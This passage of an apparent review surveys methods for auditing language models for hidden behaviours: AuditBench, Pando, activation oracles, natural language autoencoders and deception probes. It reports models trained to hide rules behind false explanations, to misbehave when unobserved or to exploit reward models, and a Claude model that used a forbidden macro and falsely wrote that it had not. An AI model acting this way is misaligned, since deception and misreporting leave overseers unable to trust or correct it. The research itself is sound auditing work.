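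The 896 runs per tool cover only 14 behaviours, some much easier to find than others, so they are not independent tests. If they were, the standard error of the 35.5 per cent success rate would be √(0.355 × 0.645 / 896), or 1.6 percentage points. If the agent always found a given behaviour or never did, the effective sample size would be 14 and the standard error 12.8 points. The true standard error is somewhere between the two. Comparisons between tools are more reliable than this range suggests, because every tool was tested on the same behaviours. However, Sheshadri and colleagues had used six of the 14 behaviours to develop the tools, so those six were not entirely new tests.

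Researchers' record of what they trained a model to do can also be incomplete. After the first experiments, Sheshadri and colleagues found that many of the KTO models sometimes continued past the end of their response and wrote the user's reply. On average, 11.2 per cent of the KTO training pairs mistakenly had a user's message in place of the assistant's. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. In the worst affected model, the rate of these user replies on a set of test prompts fell from 66.3 to 0.6 per cent.

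Before the correction, an investigator who correctly reported this habit would have been marked wrong under the answer key. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with quirks that Llama had before they trained it.

### Hidden rules and controlled explanations

An investigator who finds a hidden behaviour with a white-box tool may not have needed the tool, because a better question might have made the model reveal it. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) call this the elicitation confounder in *Pando*. They object that AuditBench does not control what the models say about themselves or limit how many questions the agent may ask, which makes it hard to tell how much access to the internals helped.

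Pando controls both. Zhong and colleagues trained 720 versions of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model to answer yes or no according to a hidden decision tree. In one of three scenarios, the model is given ten facts about a request, such as the level of oversight, whether logging is on, and a risk score, and decides whether the request violates a policy. The hidden rule uses one to four of these facts. For example, it might depend on whether oversight is low, logging is off and the risk score is above 70.

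The models differ in how they learned to explain their decisions:

- **Truthful.** The model gives its decision and then the conditions that really determined it.
- **None.** The model learned only to say yes or no.
- **False.** The model gives the right decision according to its hidden rule, but justifies it with a different rule that uses none of the same facts.

There are 20 models with different trees for each combination of scenario, kind of explanation and number of facts in the rule, for a total of 3 × 3 × 4 × 20 = 720 models.

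An agent receives ten inputs with the model's decisions, and sometimes one tool's output on the same inputs. GPT-5.1 proposes a rule, and GPT-4.1 applies it to 90 further inputs. The score is the share of those 90 inputs on which GPT-4.1's answer matches the model's decision. Always giving the more common answer among the ten examples would score about 48 per cent.

The table gives the average scores. "Asking why" means the agent also sees what the model writes after its decision and the word "because". The two gradient methods measure how strongly each fact influences the difference between the scores for yes and no. Relevance patching does this with a modified method of passing the influence back through the network. The last row gives the score of an ordinary program that looks for decision trees consistent with the ten examples.

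| Information besides the ten examples | Truthful explanations | No explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Asking why | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| Plain gradients | 75.8% | 77.9% | 77.6% |
| SAE features, chosen by gradient | 72.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% |
| Logit lens | 72.8% | 74.6% | 75.5% |
| Circuit tracing | 70.7% | 73.3% | 75.5% |
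| None, but assuming a decision tree | 76.3% | 77.1% | 78.5% |

Asking the models worked best when they explained themselves truthfully. When they didn't, the gradient methods added roughly 3 to 5 points, and the other white-box tools added almost nothing. An agent that asked for explanations and got false ones scored slightly worse than an agent with only the examples.

The prediction scores understate how well relevance patching identified the right facts. For models without explanations, Zhong and colleagues compared the facts in each proposed rule with those in the true one. The average F1 was 78.4 per cent with relevance patching and 61.6 per cent with the examples alone. To predict decisions, an agent also needs to know the exact thresholds and how the conditions combine, which are hard to work out from ten examples. On rules with four facts, relevance patching reached only 60.8 per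 cent accuracy.

To find out why the other tools failed, Zhong and colleagues analysed the scores that each tool gave to each fact. With relevance patching, whether a fact belonged to the hidden rule explained a further 56 per cent of the variation in scores, after accounting for the fact's identity and value. With the logit lens, it explained only 2 per cent, while the fact's identity explained 47 per cent. The logit lens picks up what the input is about, so it might give a car's brand a high score in every model, even those whose decisions don't depend on the brand.

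They also had Claude Code spend about 25 hours trying to improve the agent. After 78 experiments, the agent had gained another one or two points over relevance patching.

The last row of the table complicates the case for the gradient methods. A program with no access to the internals performed nearly as well as relevance patching, and almost matched it on the models with false explanations. The program had the advantage of being told that the rule was a decision tree, which a real auditor would not know. Still, the examples apparently contained some of the information that the gradients provided, and GPT-5.1 had failed to extract it.

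### A limit on what internal access can add

Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much any white-box tool can improve predictions. Let Y be the model's decision on a new input X, D the examples, V whatever explanation the model gives, and W the output of the tool. Write Acc for the accuracy of the best possible predictor with the stated information. Then

Acc(D, V, W) − Acc(D, V) ≤ √(I/2)

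where I is the conditional mutual information between Y and W. This is the average amount that the tool's output tells us about the decision once we already have the examples, the explanation and the new input. The formula measures it in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

To see why the limit holds, suppose the probability of a yes, given the available information, is p. The best guess is then right with probability ½ + |p − ½|. The tool's output changes p, and accuracy cannot improve by more than the average size of that change. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, limits how much a probability can change for a given amount of information, which is why the limit contains a square root.

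For a gain of 5 percentage points in accuracy, I must be at least 2 × 0.05², or 0.005 nats, which is less than 1 per cent of the information needed to settle an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Suppose p is 50 per cent, and the tool moves it to either 55 or 45 per cent with equal probability. The best guess is then right 55 per cent of the time, and the tool has supplied 0.00501 nats, almost exactly the minimum.

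More information does not always improve accuracy. If the probability of a yes answer starts at 90 per cent and the tool moves it to 85 or 95, the best guess is still yes, so accuracy stays the same.

The formula is most useful when it gives zero. If a model's explanation is true and complete, it already determines every decision, so a tool has nothing to add. A benchmark made of such models could never show that white-box access has value, however good the tools were. Nor could a benchmark in which the agent can work out the rule by asking enough questions.

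The limit applies to the best possible predictors, and GPT-5.1 is not one. A tool can help a weak predictor just by drawing attention to something already in the examples. The measured gain from relevance patching therefore does not prove that it supplied 0.004 nats of new information, and the decision-tree program's result is a reason to suspect that it supplied less.

### Traces that the training leaves behind

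Planted behaviours may be unusually easy to see in a model's activations. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared models before and after training on a narrow subject:

1. Run both versions on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text that has nothing to do with the subject.
2. At each of the first five tokens, subtract the original model's activation from the trained model's, and average the differences over all the samples.
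3. Translate the average difference into words, and also add it to the trained model's activations while it answers unrelated questions.

One model had learned false facts about baking cakes. The words decoded from the average difference between its activations and the base model's included "Culinary". When Minder and colleagues amplified this difference, the model brought baking into its answer to an unrelated request.

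An agent running on GPT-5 received such activation results and could question the two versions of the model five times. It identified the general subject of the training for 91 per cent of 33 models. An agent without the activation results managed 39 per cent, even with 50 questions. On finer details, the agent with the activation results earned at least four points out of five for 30 per cent of the models, and the other agent did so for 1 per cent.

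Minder and colleagues interpret this apparent success of white-box methods as a warning about the test models. Every training example was about the same subject, so the models apparently learned to represent that subject even when processing unrelated text. Broad training of the kind that turns a language model into a chat assistant left few or no traces. When Minder and colleagues mixed the narrow training data with an equal amount of ordinary text, no agent averaged more than two points out of five in any setting. In some models, the mixing also weakened the false beliefs that the training was meant to instil.

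AuditBench's transcript models are harder to audit than its document models, perhaps partly because half of their original training conversations were general, whereas the documents were all about PRISM-4 and its behaviour.

*The Model Organism Lottery* compares training methods more directly by using several to train the same behaviour into models. Activation oracles' performance varied substantially between the methods, even when the models showed the behaviour equally strongly. So a tool's score on planted behaviours depends partly on how researchers plant them, a choice they don't make when a behaviour arises unintentionally.

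Researchers have seldom checked how natural their test models are, although they could. *How to train your model organism* (2026) argues that a model should reliably show the planted behaviour and remain about as capable as the original. It reviews earlier work for five measurements, including general chat ability and how natural the activations are. It lists only one of these for Marks and colleagues, the rate at which the model shows the behaviour.

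### Looking for something that is certainly there

Every AuditBench model has a hidden behaviour, so an investigator who always assumes there is one will be right. The success rates measure how often the agent finds the behaviour. An overseer also needs to know how often the agent would report a hidden behaviour in a model that has none, which these rates don't measure.

Anthropic addressed this in another game, in which a human auditor and an automated agent had to tell three models that sabotage work inside the company from two harmless ones. This is closer to a real audit, although the sabotaging models were not trained to avoid detection. Two harmless models are far too few to measure the false-alarm rate. An auditor who wrongly flagged harmless models 78 per cent of the time would still have about a 5 per cent chance of clearing both.

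Zhong and colleagues argue that failure in their artificial setting is informative because the setting is easier than a real audit. Pando's rules are short, the relevant facts are stated openly in the input, and the models have only 2 billion parameters. If most white-box tools cannot beat ten examples there, they say, the tools are unlikely to be able to audit a real system. Gupta and colleagues made the same argument for InterpBench.

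Pando should have been easy for the logit lens and circuit tracing. They are meant to show what leads to a model's output, and a rule about one or two visible facts is a fair test of that. It is less clear that Pando is easy for SAEs. Zhong and colleagues used SAEs that other researchers had trained on Gemma 2 before any of these rules existed. An SAE may well have a feature for cars or prices, but there is no reason to expect one for the role of price in an arbitrary rule trained into the model later. A behaviour that a model acquired during its main training might be easier for an SAE to represent. AuditBench's SAEs also predate its planted behaviours, but those behaviours have recognisable subjects, such as regulation, and the features sometimes helped.

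Sheshadri and colleagues draw a more cautious conclusion from their results and recommend testing tools on behaviours planted in many different ways, because nobody knows which way comes closest to how problems will arise in future models.

### Behaviours that nobody planted

A few hidden behaviours of ordinary models are well enough established to serve as tests. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) used two of them in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. Gemma 3 expresses apparent distress after several turns of conversation, and Qwen3.6 sometimes claims to have run code when it has no way to run it.

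The method trains a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour while updating only a small, random fraction of the trainable parameters. A model that already has the behaviour should need less training to show it openly. The score is the strength of the behaviour after this limited training divided by its strength after training all the parameters. With 5 per cent of the parameters, Qwen3.6 scored 0.64 for pretending to run code. It scored 0.00 for both lashing out at users and recommending hard drugs, which it was not known to do.

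Kane and colleagues also tested the method on planted behaviours. They trained five models to misbehave only when told that nobody would review their responses, along with five control models that never misbehaved. Ten kinds of black-box attack failed to distinguish the two groups, but limited training succeeded. It also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the Qwen model they came from, even though the training examples were related to the hidden behaviours but did not match them exactly. Kane and colleagues had first screened the AuditBench models for how clearly they showed their behaviour.

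The auditor must already suspect a particular behaviour to use the method, so it could confirm one of an investigator's ten guesses but would not generate them. Kane and colleagues have not compared it with other methods in a realistic audit.

The answer key for Qwen3.6 comes from Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), who ran a large automated search for prompts that trigger strange behaviour. The search found prompts that make the model pretend to run code, which confirms that it can do so. It found no prompts that make the model lash out or recommend drugs, but such prompts may still exist.

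## Models that put another model's activations into words

Most white-box tools give an investigator numbers, lists of tokens or labelled features that the investigator has to interpret. An activation verbalizer is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in ordinary language. Its descriptions are much easier to read but hard to check, because a language model can write a convincing sentence whether or not the activation supports it.

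To train activation oracles, one kind of verbalizer, researchers use questions about activations whose answers they already know. They don't need known answers to train natural language autoencoders, which learn to write descriptions from which a second network can rebuild the activation.

### Activation oracles

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) took a copy of the model they wanted to study and trained it as an "oracle" that accepts activations as part of its prompt. The prompt contains a question and a placeholder token for each activation. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers scale each activation to the length of the vector at its placeholder and add it to that vector. The oracle then answers the question in words.

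They might take three activations from a film review, for instance, and ask whether the review is positive. They can mark the answer because they have the review. The training data contained about a million examples of three kinds:

- **Classification.** Yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether it is in a given language or makes a true statement.
- **Hidden instructions.** Questions about a conversation in which the target model had instructions to talk like a pirate, say, or to obey some constraint.
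- **Missing text.** Requests for up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the activations.

All these answers come from text that the researchers have. To see whether the oracles could answer other kinds of questions, they used secret-word models. Cywiński and colleagues had made these by training 20 versions of Gemma 2 to play the game Taboo, in which each model gives hints about its own secret word but never says it. The word is not in the prompt or the training data, and 90 per cent of that data was general chat, which should reduce the obvious traces that narrow training leaves.

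On the Taboo models, the oracle gave the right word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier white-box tool. On models that followed coded instructions without disclosing it, the oracle scored 59 per cent, compared with 52. The training evidently carried over to new kinds of question. But an investigator working on the Taboo models would have received a wrong word about four times in five, and could not have told it was wrong unless the right one kept coming up. Oracles also helped with some, but not all, of AuditBench's planted behaviours.

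The wording of a question can affect an oracle's answer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained their own oracles and found that simple rewordings changed the scores by up to 10 per cent. When they asked one oracle about a model's answer to a query on bypassing electronic locks, it invented an unrelated story about memorable brand names. They had trained the oracles on a single, narrow set of questions, which probably made both problems worse.

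### How a natural language autoencoder learns

Researchers can train an oracle only on questions they can answer, and these are seldom the ones they most want to ask. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore developed natural language autoencoders (NLAs). An NLA has a verbalizer, which turns an activation into a few short paragraphs, and a reconstructor, which turns those paragraphs back into an activation. The training aims to bring the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original:

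1. Run the target model on a large body of text and save its activations at one layer, scaling each to length 1.
2. Make two copies of the target model. The copy that will become the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the chosen one.
3. Have another language model read excerpts from the text and write down what a model would need to keep track of at the end of each. Train the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. This is the warm start.
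4. Put a new activation into the verbalizer's prompt, in place of a word, and let the verbalizer write a description.
5. Give only the description to the reconstructor, and measure the squared distance between the activation it produces and the original.
6. Use reinforcement learning to make the verbalizer favour descriptions that lead to small errors, and ordinary regression to make the reconstructor more accurate. A penalty keeps the verbalizer close to the writing style it learned in the warm start.
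7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 with many more activations.

The warm start matters because reconstruction doesn't require readable English. In early experiments without it, some runs began producing garbled text even as reconstruction improved.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the quality of reconstruction as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h is an activation, ĥ is its reconstruction, h̄ is the average activation, and E means the average over many activations. Suppose there are only two activations, (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the reconstructor returns (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.96, 0.28). The squared errors are 0.40 and 0.08, which average 0.24. Always guessing the average activation, (0, 0), would give a squared error of 1 both times. The FVE is 1 − 0.24/1, or 0.76.

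For NLAs trained on three Claude models, the FVE was typically between 0.3 and 0.4 after the warm start, and reached 0.6 to 0.8 with reinforcement learning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested the descriptions on facts they expected the activations to contain, such as a user's occupation when the context implied it. The scores rose during training, though sometimes only slightly. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, went from 83 to 86 per cent on one set of classification questions. The researchers point out that a language model given the original text would probably do well on all these tests. The tests can therefore show which NLA is better, but not whether it reveals anything a reader of the text would miss.

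### Editing a description to change the model's answer

If a description captures something the model uses, changing the description and rebuilding the activation from it should change the model's behavior. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this with a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Opus 4.6 usually completes the rhyme with "rabbit", and the NLA's description of the activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit.

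They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. Then they ran both versions through the reconstructor and took the difference, Δ, between the two activations. They added it to the model's own activation h with an adjustable strength α:

h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

At a strength of 0.5 or more, the model stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were strange. Replacing the whole activation with the rebuilt one didn't change the rhyme in Opus 4.6, but it did change the rhyme in Claude Haiku 3.5 at a layer already known to matter for this behaviour.

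The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the change might simply have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. The user asks for an odd number, but the system prompt contains a formula that rewards even ones, and Opus 4.6 almost always gives an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered the model with the difference, it gave odd numbers more often. Steering in a random direction had less effect. However, the behaviour depends on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

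They see this as evidence that the description captures what the model believes about the reward. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) suggests a weaker reading, in which the added vector carries the content of the edit and so works much like a prompt saying that even numbers bring a penalty. The experiment does show that the reconstructor can turn an edit in English into a direction that affects the model in the expected way. The evidence about the original description would be stronger if the same edit had less effect when made to a false description of the same activation.

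### Invented details and copied text

NLA descriptions often contain false statements about the text the model was reading. The description of the rabbit couplet included a line about wearing a white jacket, which appears nowhere in the prompt. A description of a passage about Korean historical records named a source that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call this confabulation, and they found that its rate was substantial and stayed roughly flat throughout training.

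The NLA's claims about the general theme of a text are more often true than its claims about names or quotations, and even its false claims are usually somewhat related to the subject. A claim is also more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. All of this evidence concerns claims about the text, which readers can check directly, but nobody has measured how often the NLA is wrong about the model's reasoning.

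A verbalizer could also fail by repeating the input, which researchers call text inversion. This would help the reconstructor, which is a copy of the first part of the target model and can process the same words again. The description would be true, but the investigator would learn nothing new from it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw some verbatim quotation but no wholesale copying. A complete copy would not fit, because their descriptions are under 500 tokens long and the training contexts are longer.

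A reconstructor may not need a complete copy of the text, though. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained one that received only the last 12 tokens of the text and no description. It reached an FVE of 0.64, within the range Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reported for their NLAs, although the target model was different. An FVE in that range is therefore not by itself evidence that a description contains anything beyond a dozen tokens of the input.

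Bazzani and Mossing made this comparison because one of their NLAs had started to quote the text heavily. This NLA received the activations of 12 consecutive tokens instead of one, and its longest matches with the text averaged 11.2 tokens, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. It still did about as well as other versions on most of their tests, so the copying had not yet made its descriptions noticeably less useful.

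The verbalizer and reconstructor might also develop a private code, in which ordinary words carry information that a human reader would miss. This does not seem to have happened so far. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly.

### Identifying an activation without describing it truly

Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction would be the wrong test even if the verbalizer never copied the text or used a code. Their example is a description with two claims, that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right region of activation space. The second is the one an overseer would care about, but it affects the score only by changing how close the rebuilt activation is to the original.

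Suppose the first part alone gives a squared error of 0.30, and adding "the model is softening bad news" lowers it to 0.28 (the numbers are invented). Adding "the model is apologising for its own mistake" might also lower it to 0.28, because the two phrases have similar meanings and activations. Training would then reward both descriptions equally, although at most one is right about what the model is doing.

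Truth and proximity may usually go together. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from descriptions, deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more, on average, than deleting false ones. But among the false claims, deleting those related to the text did more harm than deleting unrelated ones, which Šekrst and Geld say is what one would expect if the score measures proximity. The deleted claims were all about the text, so the experiment provides little evidence on claims about the model, such as "the model is softening bad news".

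*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) measured the difference between identifying an activation and describing it truthfully. For each of 40 conversations, the reconstructor of a publicly released NLA turned the NLA's own description and several competing descriptions into activations. The test selected the description whose reconstructed activation was closest to the real one.

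The right description won all 320 comparisons against descriptions of other conversations. Another language model then rewrote each description to change a single claim, such as "trademark" to "copyright", while keeping at least 96 per cent of the wording. The original won only 60.2 per cent of comparisons against these altered versions, where guessing would win 50 per cent. Rewording a description without changing its meaning moved it only 2.1 per cent of the way towards a description of another conversation, so a private code doesn't explain the poor result on altered claims.

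Unlike any human overseer, the judge could compare each description with the activation itself. The test also used only claims about the conversation, which should be the easiest to get right. It is surprising that the same NLA was perfect at identification but so poor at telling true claims from false ones.

The second result is imprecise, however. It comes from 35 cases with a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 47 to 73 per cent. Denamganaï also had to assume that the NLA's original description was true, and these descriptions often contain invented details. If the original claim was already false, both versions were false and the comparison had no right answer. If this happened in 40 per cent of cases and the original won half of those by luck, it must have won about 67 per cent of the remaining comparisons (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 ×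 0.67 ≈ 0.60). That would still be far too low to rely on.

### When better reconstruction makes the descriptions worse

Bazzani and Mossing wanted tests that resemble an audit but have known answers. They trained NLAs on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and tracked the scores over 500 rounds of reinforcement learning. All the scores improved dramatically in the first 100 rounds, then diverged.

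| What the description should reveal | Where the answer comes from | After round 100 |
|---|---|---|
| The secret word of a Taboo model | The model's training | Kept rising for most of training |
| A concept added to the activations | The researchers added it | Kept rising for most of training |
| Whether a misleading hint caused a wrong answer | Running the model without the hint | Flat |
| The age group of a blog's author | Records of the authors | Flat |
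| The period in which someone wrote a book | The book's date | Fell |
| A plausible method for solving a maths problem | Another language model's judgement | Fell |

The last two scores fell while reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the lost information did too little to help rebuild the activation, so the verbalizer replaced it with information that helped more. If the method for a maths problem accounted for 1 per cent of the variance in the activations, a description that omitted it could still have an FVE of 0.99. The maths score is weaker evidence than the book score because the judge only decided whether a method was plausible, and nobody knew which method Qwen had used.

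The questions about authors and books also test the worry about text inversion. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen to guess an author's age group, a book's period or the native language of someone writing in English. Qwen saw either the text or the NLA's descriptions of a few activations from it. Qwen did better with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 wordings of the question they tried.

Repeating the text could hardly have this effect, so the NLA must have added something, though not all of it may have come from the activations. The verbalizer is a language model trained on summaries by Claude Sonnet 4.6, and it may have drawn its own conclusions about the author. When Claude Opus 4.8 read the texts directly, it was much more accurate than Qwen, so an overseer with access to a stronger model might have little need for the descriptions in this case.

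Bazzani and Mossing fed activations from 28 layers, instead of one, to the NLA's verbalizer, along with a weighted average of the activations at earlier tokens. For the last 50 rounds of training, a judge also rewarded true claims about the text and penalised false ones. Together these changes improved most of the scores, including the share of claims about the text that were true. When the judge took part throughout training, the NLA made fewer false claims mainly by becoming vague, so truth alone is not a good enough target. One such NLA described an announcement about a Korean language programme as an academic event that probably involved a university.

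The changes didn't help with misleading hints. In this test, Qwen received 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square next to each correct answer, then a final question with the square next to a wrong one. The hint had caused the mistake if Qwen chose the marked answer but answered correctly without the square, but not if it gave the same wrong answer either way. To tell these cases apart, a description must reveal how Qwen would have answered without the square, and the activation may not contain that information.

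The researchers also looked for signs that Qwen represents its own fabrications. They gave it clerical tasks with a broken tool and kept the cases in which it reliably made up the missing fact without saying so. Some of the NLA's descriptions of these cases mentioned fake or mock records, while only about 1 per cent did when Qwen had invented nothing. Averaging the activations over several tokens before describing them helped here, because the sign was present throughout the invented passage, but it made the secret word harder to find in the Taboo models. An investigator who wants to save money on a long transcript by averaging would have to know in advance whether it would help or hurt.

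### Predicting the effect of a different prompt

Bazzani and Mossing link their result on hints to a larger study by Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026). *Would this change your answer?* tested whether verbalizers help explain the behaviour of ordinary models that nobody has trained to hide anything. The causes of such behaviour are unknown, but researchers can edit a prompt and measure how the behaviour changes.

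In one of their examples, Gemma 3 had to explain a function in a computer program, randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, Gemma wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, although the function actually returns numbers from 2 to 11. After the researchers renamed the two parameters "a" and "b", Gemma made this mistake in only one of 30 responses, so the original names had apparently misled it.

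An automated system found thousands of such cases, mostly in real conversations with users. Claude Opus 4.8 then read each conversation and estimated the probability that a particular edit would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. Half of the edits had changed it by at least 50 points and the other half by no more than 15, so the right answers were clear. In some versions of the test, Opus could also query an activation oracle, an NLA or a set of SAE features up to five times.

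None of the three tools improved its predictions, either across almost 1,300 edits on Gemma 3 or across about 1,500 on Qwen3-8B. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions, and after Claude Fable 5 had spent a night adjusting the prompts and settings for each tool. Three of the four researchers had worked on NLAs, so they had no obvious reason to design an unfair test.

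The tools' outputs did affect Opus's predictions, but they sometimes corrected it and sometimes misled it, and the two effects cancelled out. The outputs nearly always mentioned both the thing the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but rarely connected them. Among the edits that did change the behaviour, the NLA's output explicitly stated a causal link between the two in only 0.6 per cent of cases.

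This helps explain why verbalizers do better on planted behaviours. With a Taboo model, an investigator can look for a concept that is active but unmentioned in the conversation. In the Gemma example, the cause is already in the text Opus could read. A description that mentions "max" and "min" only repeats that text, without showing whether those names led to the mistake.

Verbalizers may still be useful despite this result. Some of the effects may be impossible to predict without running the edited prompt, and anyone who can run it doesn't need a prediction. Karvonen and colleagues chose these questions as a substitute for harder ones that no simple edit could settle, such as whether an unstated suspicion affected a model's behaviour. A tool might do better on those. But a conversation doesn't determine how a model would respond to a different prompt, so the tools could have helped with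 these predictions, and they didn't.

Their measured results could also serve as training data. After training on many such experiments on itself, Qwen3-8B predicted the effects of new edits about as well as Opus 4.8 did. But a Llama model trained on the same data about Qwen did just as well, so the researchers found no evidence that a model has special access to the causes of its own behaviour. They suggest training verbalizers on this kind of data because it would at least teach the verbalizers about causes that someone has checked.

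### How Anthropic uses the descriptions

Anthropic has used NLAs in its pre-release reviews of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. In one training task, Mythos Preview had instructions not to use macros, but it used one and added a line to its code saying that it had not. The NLA's descriptions referred to a grader and to misleading it, although the model had written nothing about either.

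Anthropic's researchers read the descriptions for themes instead of trusting single claims, and try to confirm findings by other methods, according to *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). Reading for themes should remove many invented details, since the descriptions' claims about the text are more often right about themes than about details. It is less clear that this helps with claims about reasoning. If the warm start biased a verbalizer towards describing a certain kind of thought, it might repeat the same mistake at every token, and the repetition would make the mistake look more credible.

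Other methods can provide very strong confirmation of a hypothesis that the descriptions suggest. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian or another language to a prompt in English. The NLA's descriptions mentioned the language long before the reply began, as if the user were secretly a Russian speaker. This led researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response. That finding does not depend on whether the descriptions were accurate.

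The NLA's contribution is harder to judge. Karvonen and colleagues described this case and three others from the NLA work to older Claude models, without mentioning the causes, and asked for five possible explanations of each. In every case, the cause the NLA had suggested was among the first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. The people who wrote the descriptions already knew the causes and may have hinted at them. Even so, the experiment suggests someone could have thought of the same explanations without an NLA.

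Anthropic also argues that NLAs are useful in audits. In a new version of the auditing game, an agent had to discover that a model was knowingly exploiting the errors of reward models. Without access to the training data, the agent succeeded in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts with an NLA and in less than 3 per cent without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. The NLA was not trained on the documents that gave the model this objective, although its verbalizer began as a copy of the model that had been trained on them.

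This is the best evidence that NLA descriptions can help overseers learn something they want to know. The agent still failed more than five-sixths of the time, and the NLA didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours it found. The choice of layer also mattered. NLAs trained on a later layer never mentioned reward models, and the researchers knew which layer to use from earlier work on the same model. They had also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals, because they thought the old rules undervalued it. When the agent could search only the data from the first stage of training, which included the documents that planted the objective, it often found them almost immediately, and the NLA didn't help. When the agent could search the data from every stage, it mostly looked in the later ones, and the NLA raised its success rate.

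Nobody can confirm a description this directly when it concerns a belief the model never states. NLA descriptions suggested that Opus 4.6 suspected a test on 26 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, and in less than 1 per cent of ordinary conversations with users. The rate rose and fell as expected when researchers steered the model towards or away from the idea of a test, and tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic. But in one evaluation where the model sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, the NLA detected the suspicion less often than simply reading the responses did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the rates only to compare conditions.

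Šekrst and Geld accept that something in the model tracks the difference between tests and real use, but they doubt that these experiments show it to be a belief about being tested. A representation of benchmark formatting or of artificial-sounding prompts could produce the same results. So their main complaint about Anthropic's advice is that it works best for ordinary behaviour that researchers can check in other ways, and worst for hidden beliefs and aims. They propose that NLAs separately report any claim about what an activation does, and that auditors treat it as a hypothesis until it passes an experiment. An experiment on suspicion of being tested would have to separate the belief from the formatting, perhaps by using real requests that look like benchmark questions and tests that look like ordinary requests.

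## Detectors of deception

A deception detector is meant to reveal when an AI model is misleading someone, even if nothing in the conversation shows it. To test one, researchers need responses they know to be deceptive and others they know to be honest. Whether a response is deceptive depends on what the model believes and intends, and nobody has an independent record of either.

### How a deception probe is trained and scored

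Most detectors that use a model's internals are probes. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues developed the best-known one in 2025. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, call it the Apollo probe and reproduce it roughly as follows:

1. Take short statements of fact. Put each in a conversation where the model has instructions to be honest, and in one where it has instructions to deceive.
2. Cut off the last five words of each statement, and save the activations at one layer for the last five tokens that remain.
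3. Train a simple classifier to tell from these activations which instructions the model had.
4. Score a new response by averaging the classifier's output over its tokens.
5. Choose a threshold that only 1 per cent of responses to ordinary requests exceed.

The training examples show the difference between two kinds of instruction, and none of them is a lie that a model told for its own reasons.

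Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested their probe on deceptive role-play, two datasets from an insider-trading simulation, and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly at a task). According to *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026), which reuses these datasets, the language model GPT-4o labelled the responses as honest, ambiguous or deceptive.

The original probe reportedly caught at least 96 per cent of deceptive responses with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this result only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code, which set the threshold using the scores of single tokens instead of whole responses. When they corrected the threshold and kept the same labels, the probe caught 73.2 per cent of the deceptive role-play responses.

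Many papers instead report the AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive response scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so guessing gives 0.5.

### The strongest results of 2026

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, report the best results so far. They trained probes to detect knowing falsehoods (statements the model itself believes to be false) rather than intent. Half of the 163,016 conversations in their training set contain such a falsehood, which usually contradicts something earlier in the text or a well-known fact. In one kind of conversation, an assistant gives a false answer and then says "Yes" when the user asks whether it answered accurately. Anyone can check whether such a conversation is labeled correctly without knowing anything about the model.

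They then tested the probes on falsehoods that nobody could identify from the text alone. In one test, two models denied having a certain hidden goal, but one had been trained to pursue it. The best probe separated the false denials from the true ones with an AUROC of 0.995. It flagged 94 per cent of the false denials and 3 per cent of the true ones.

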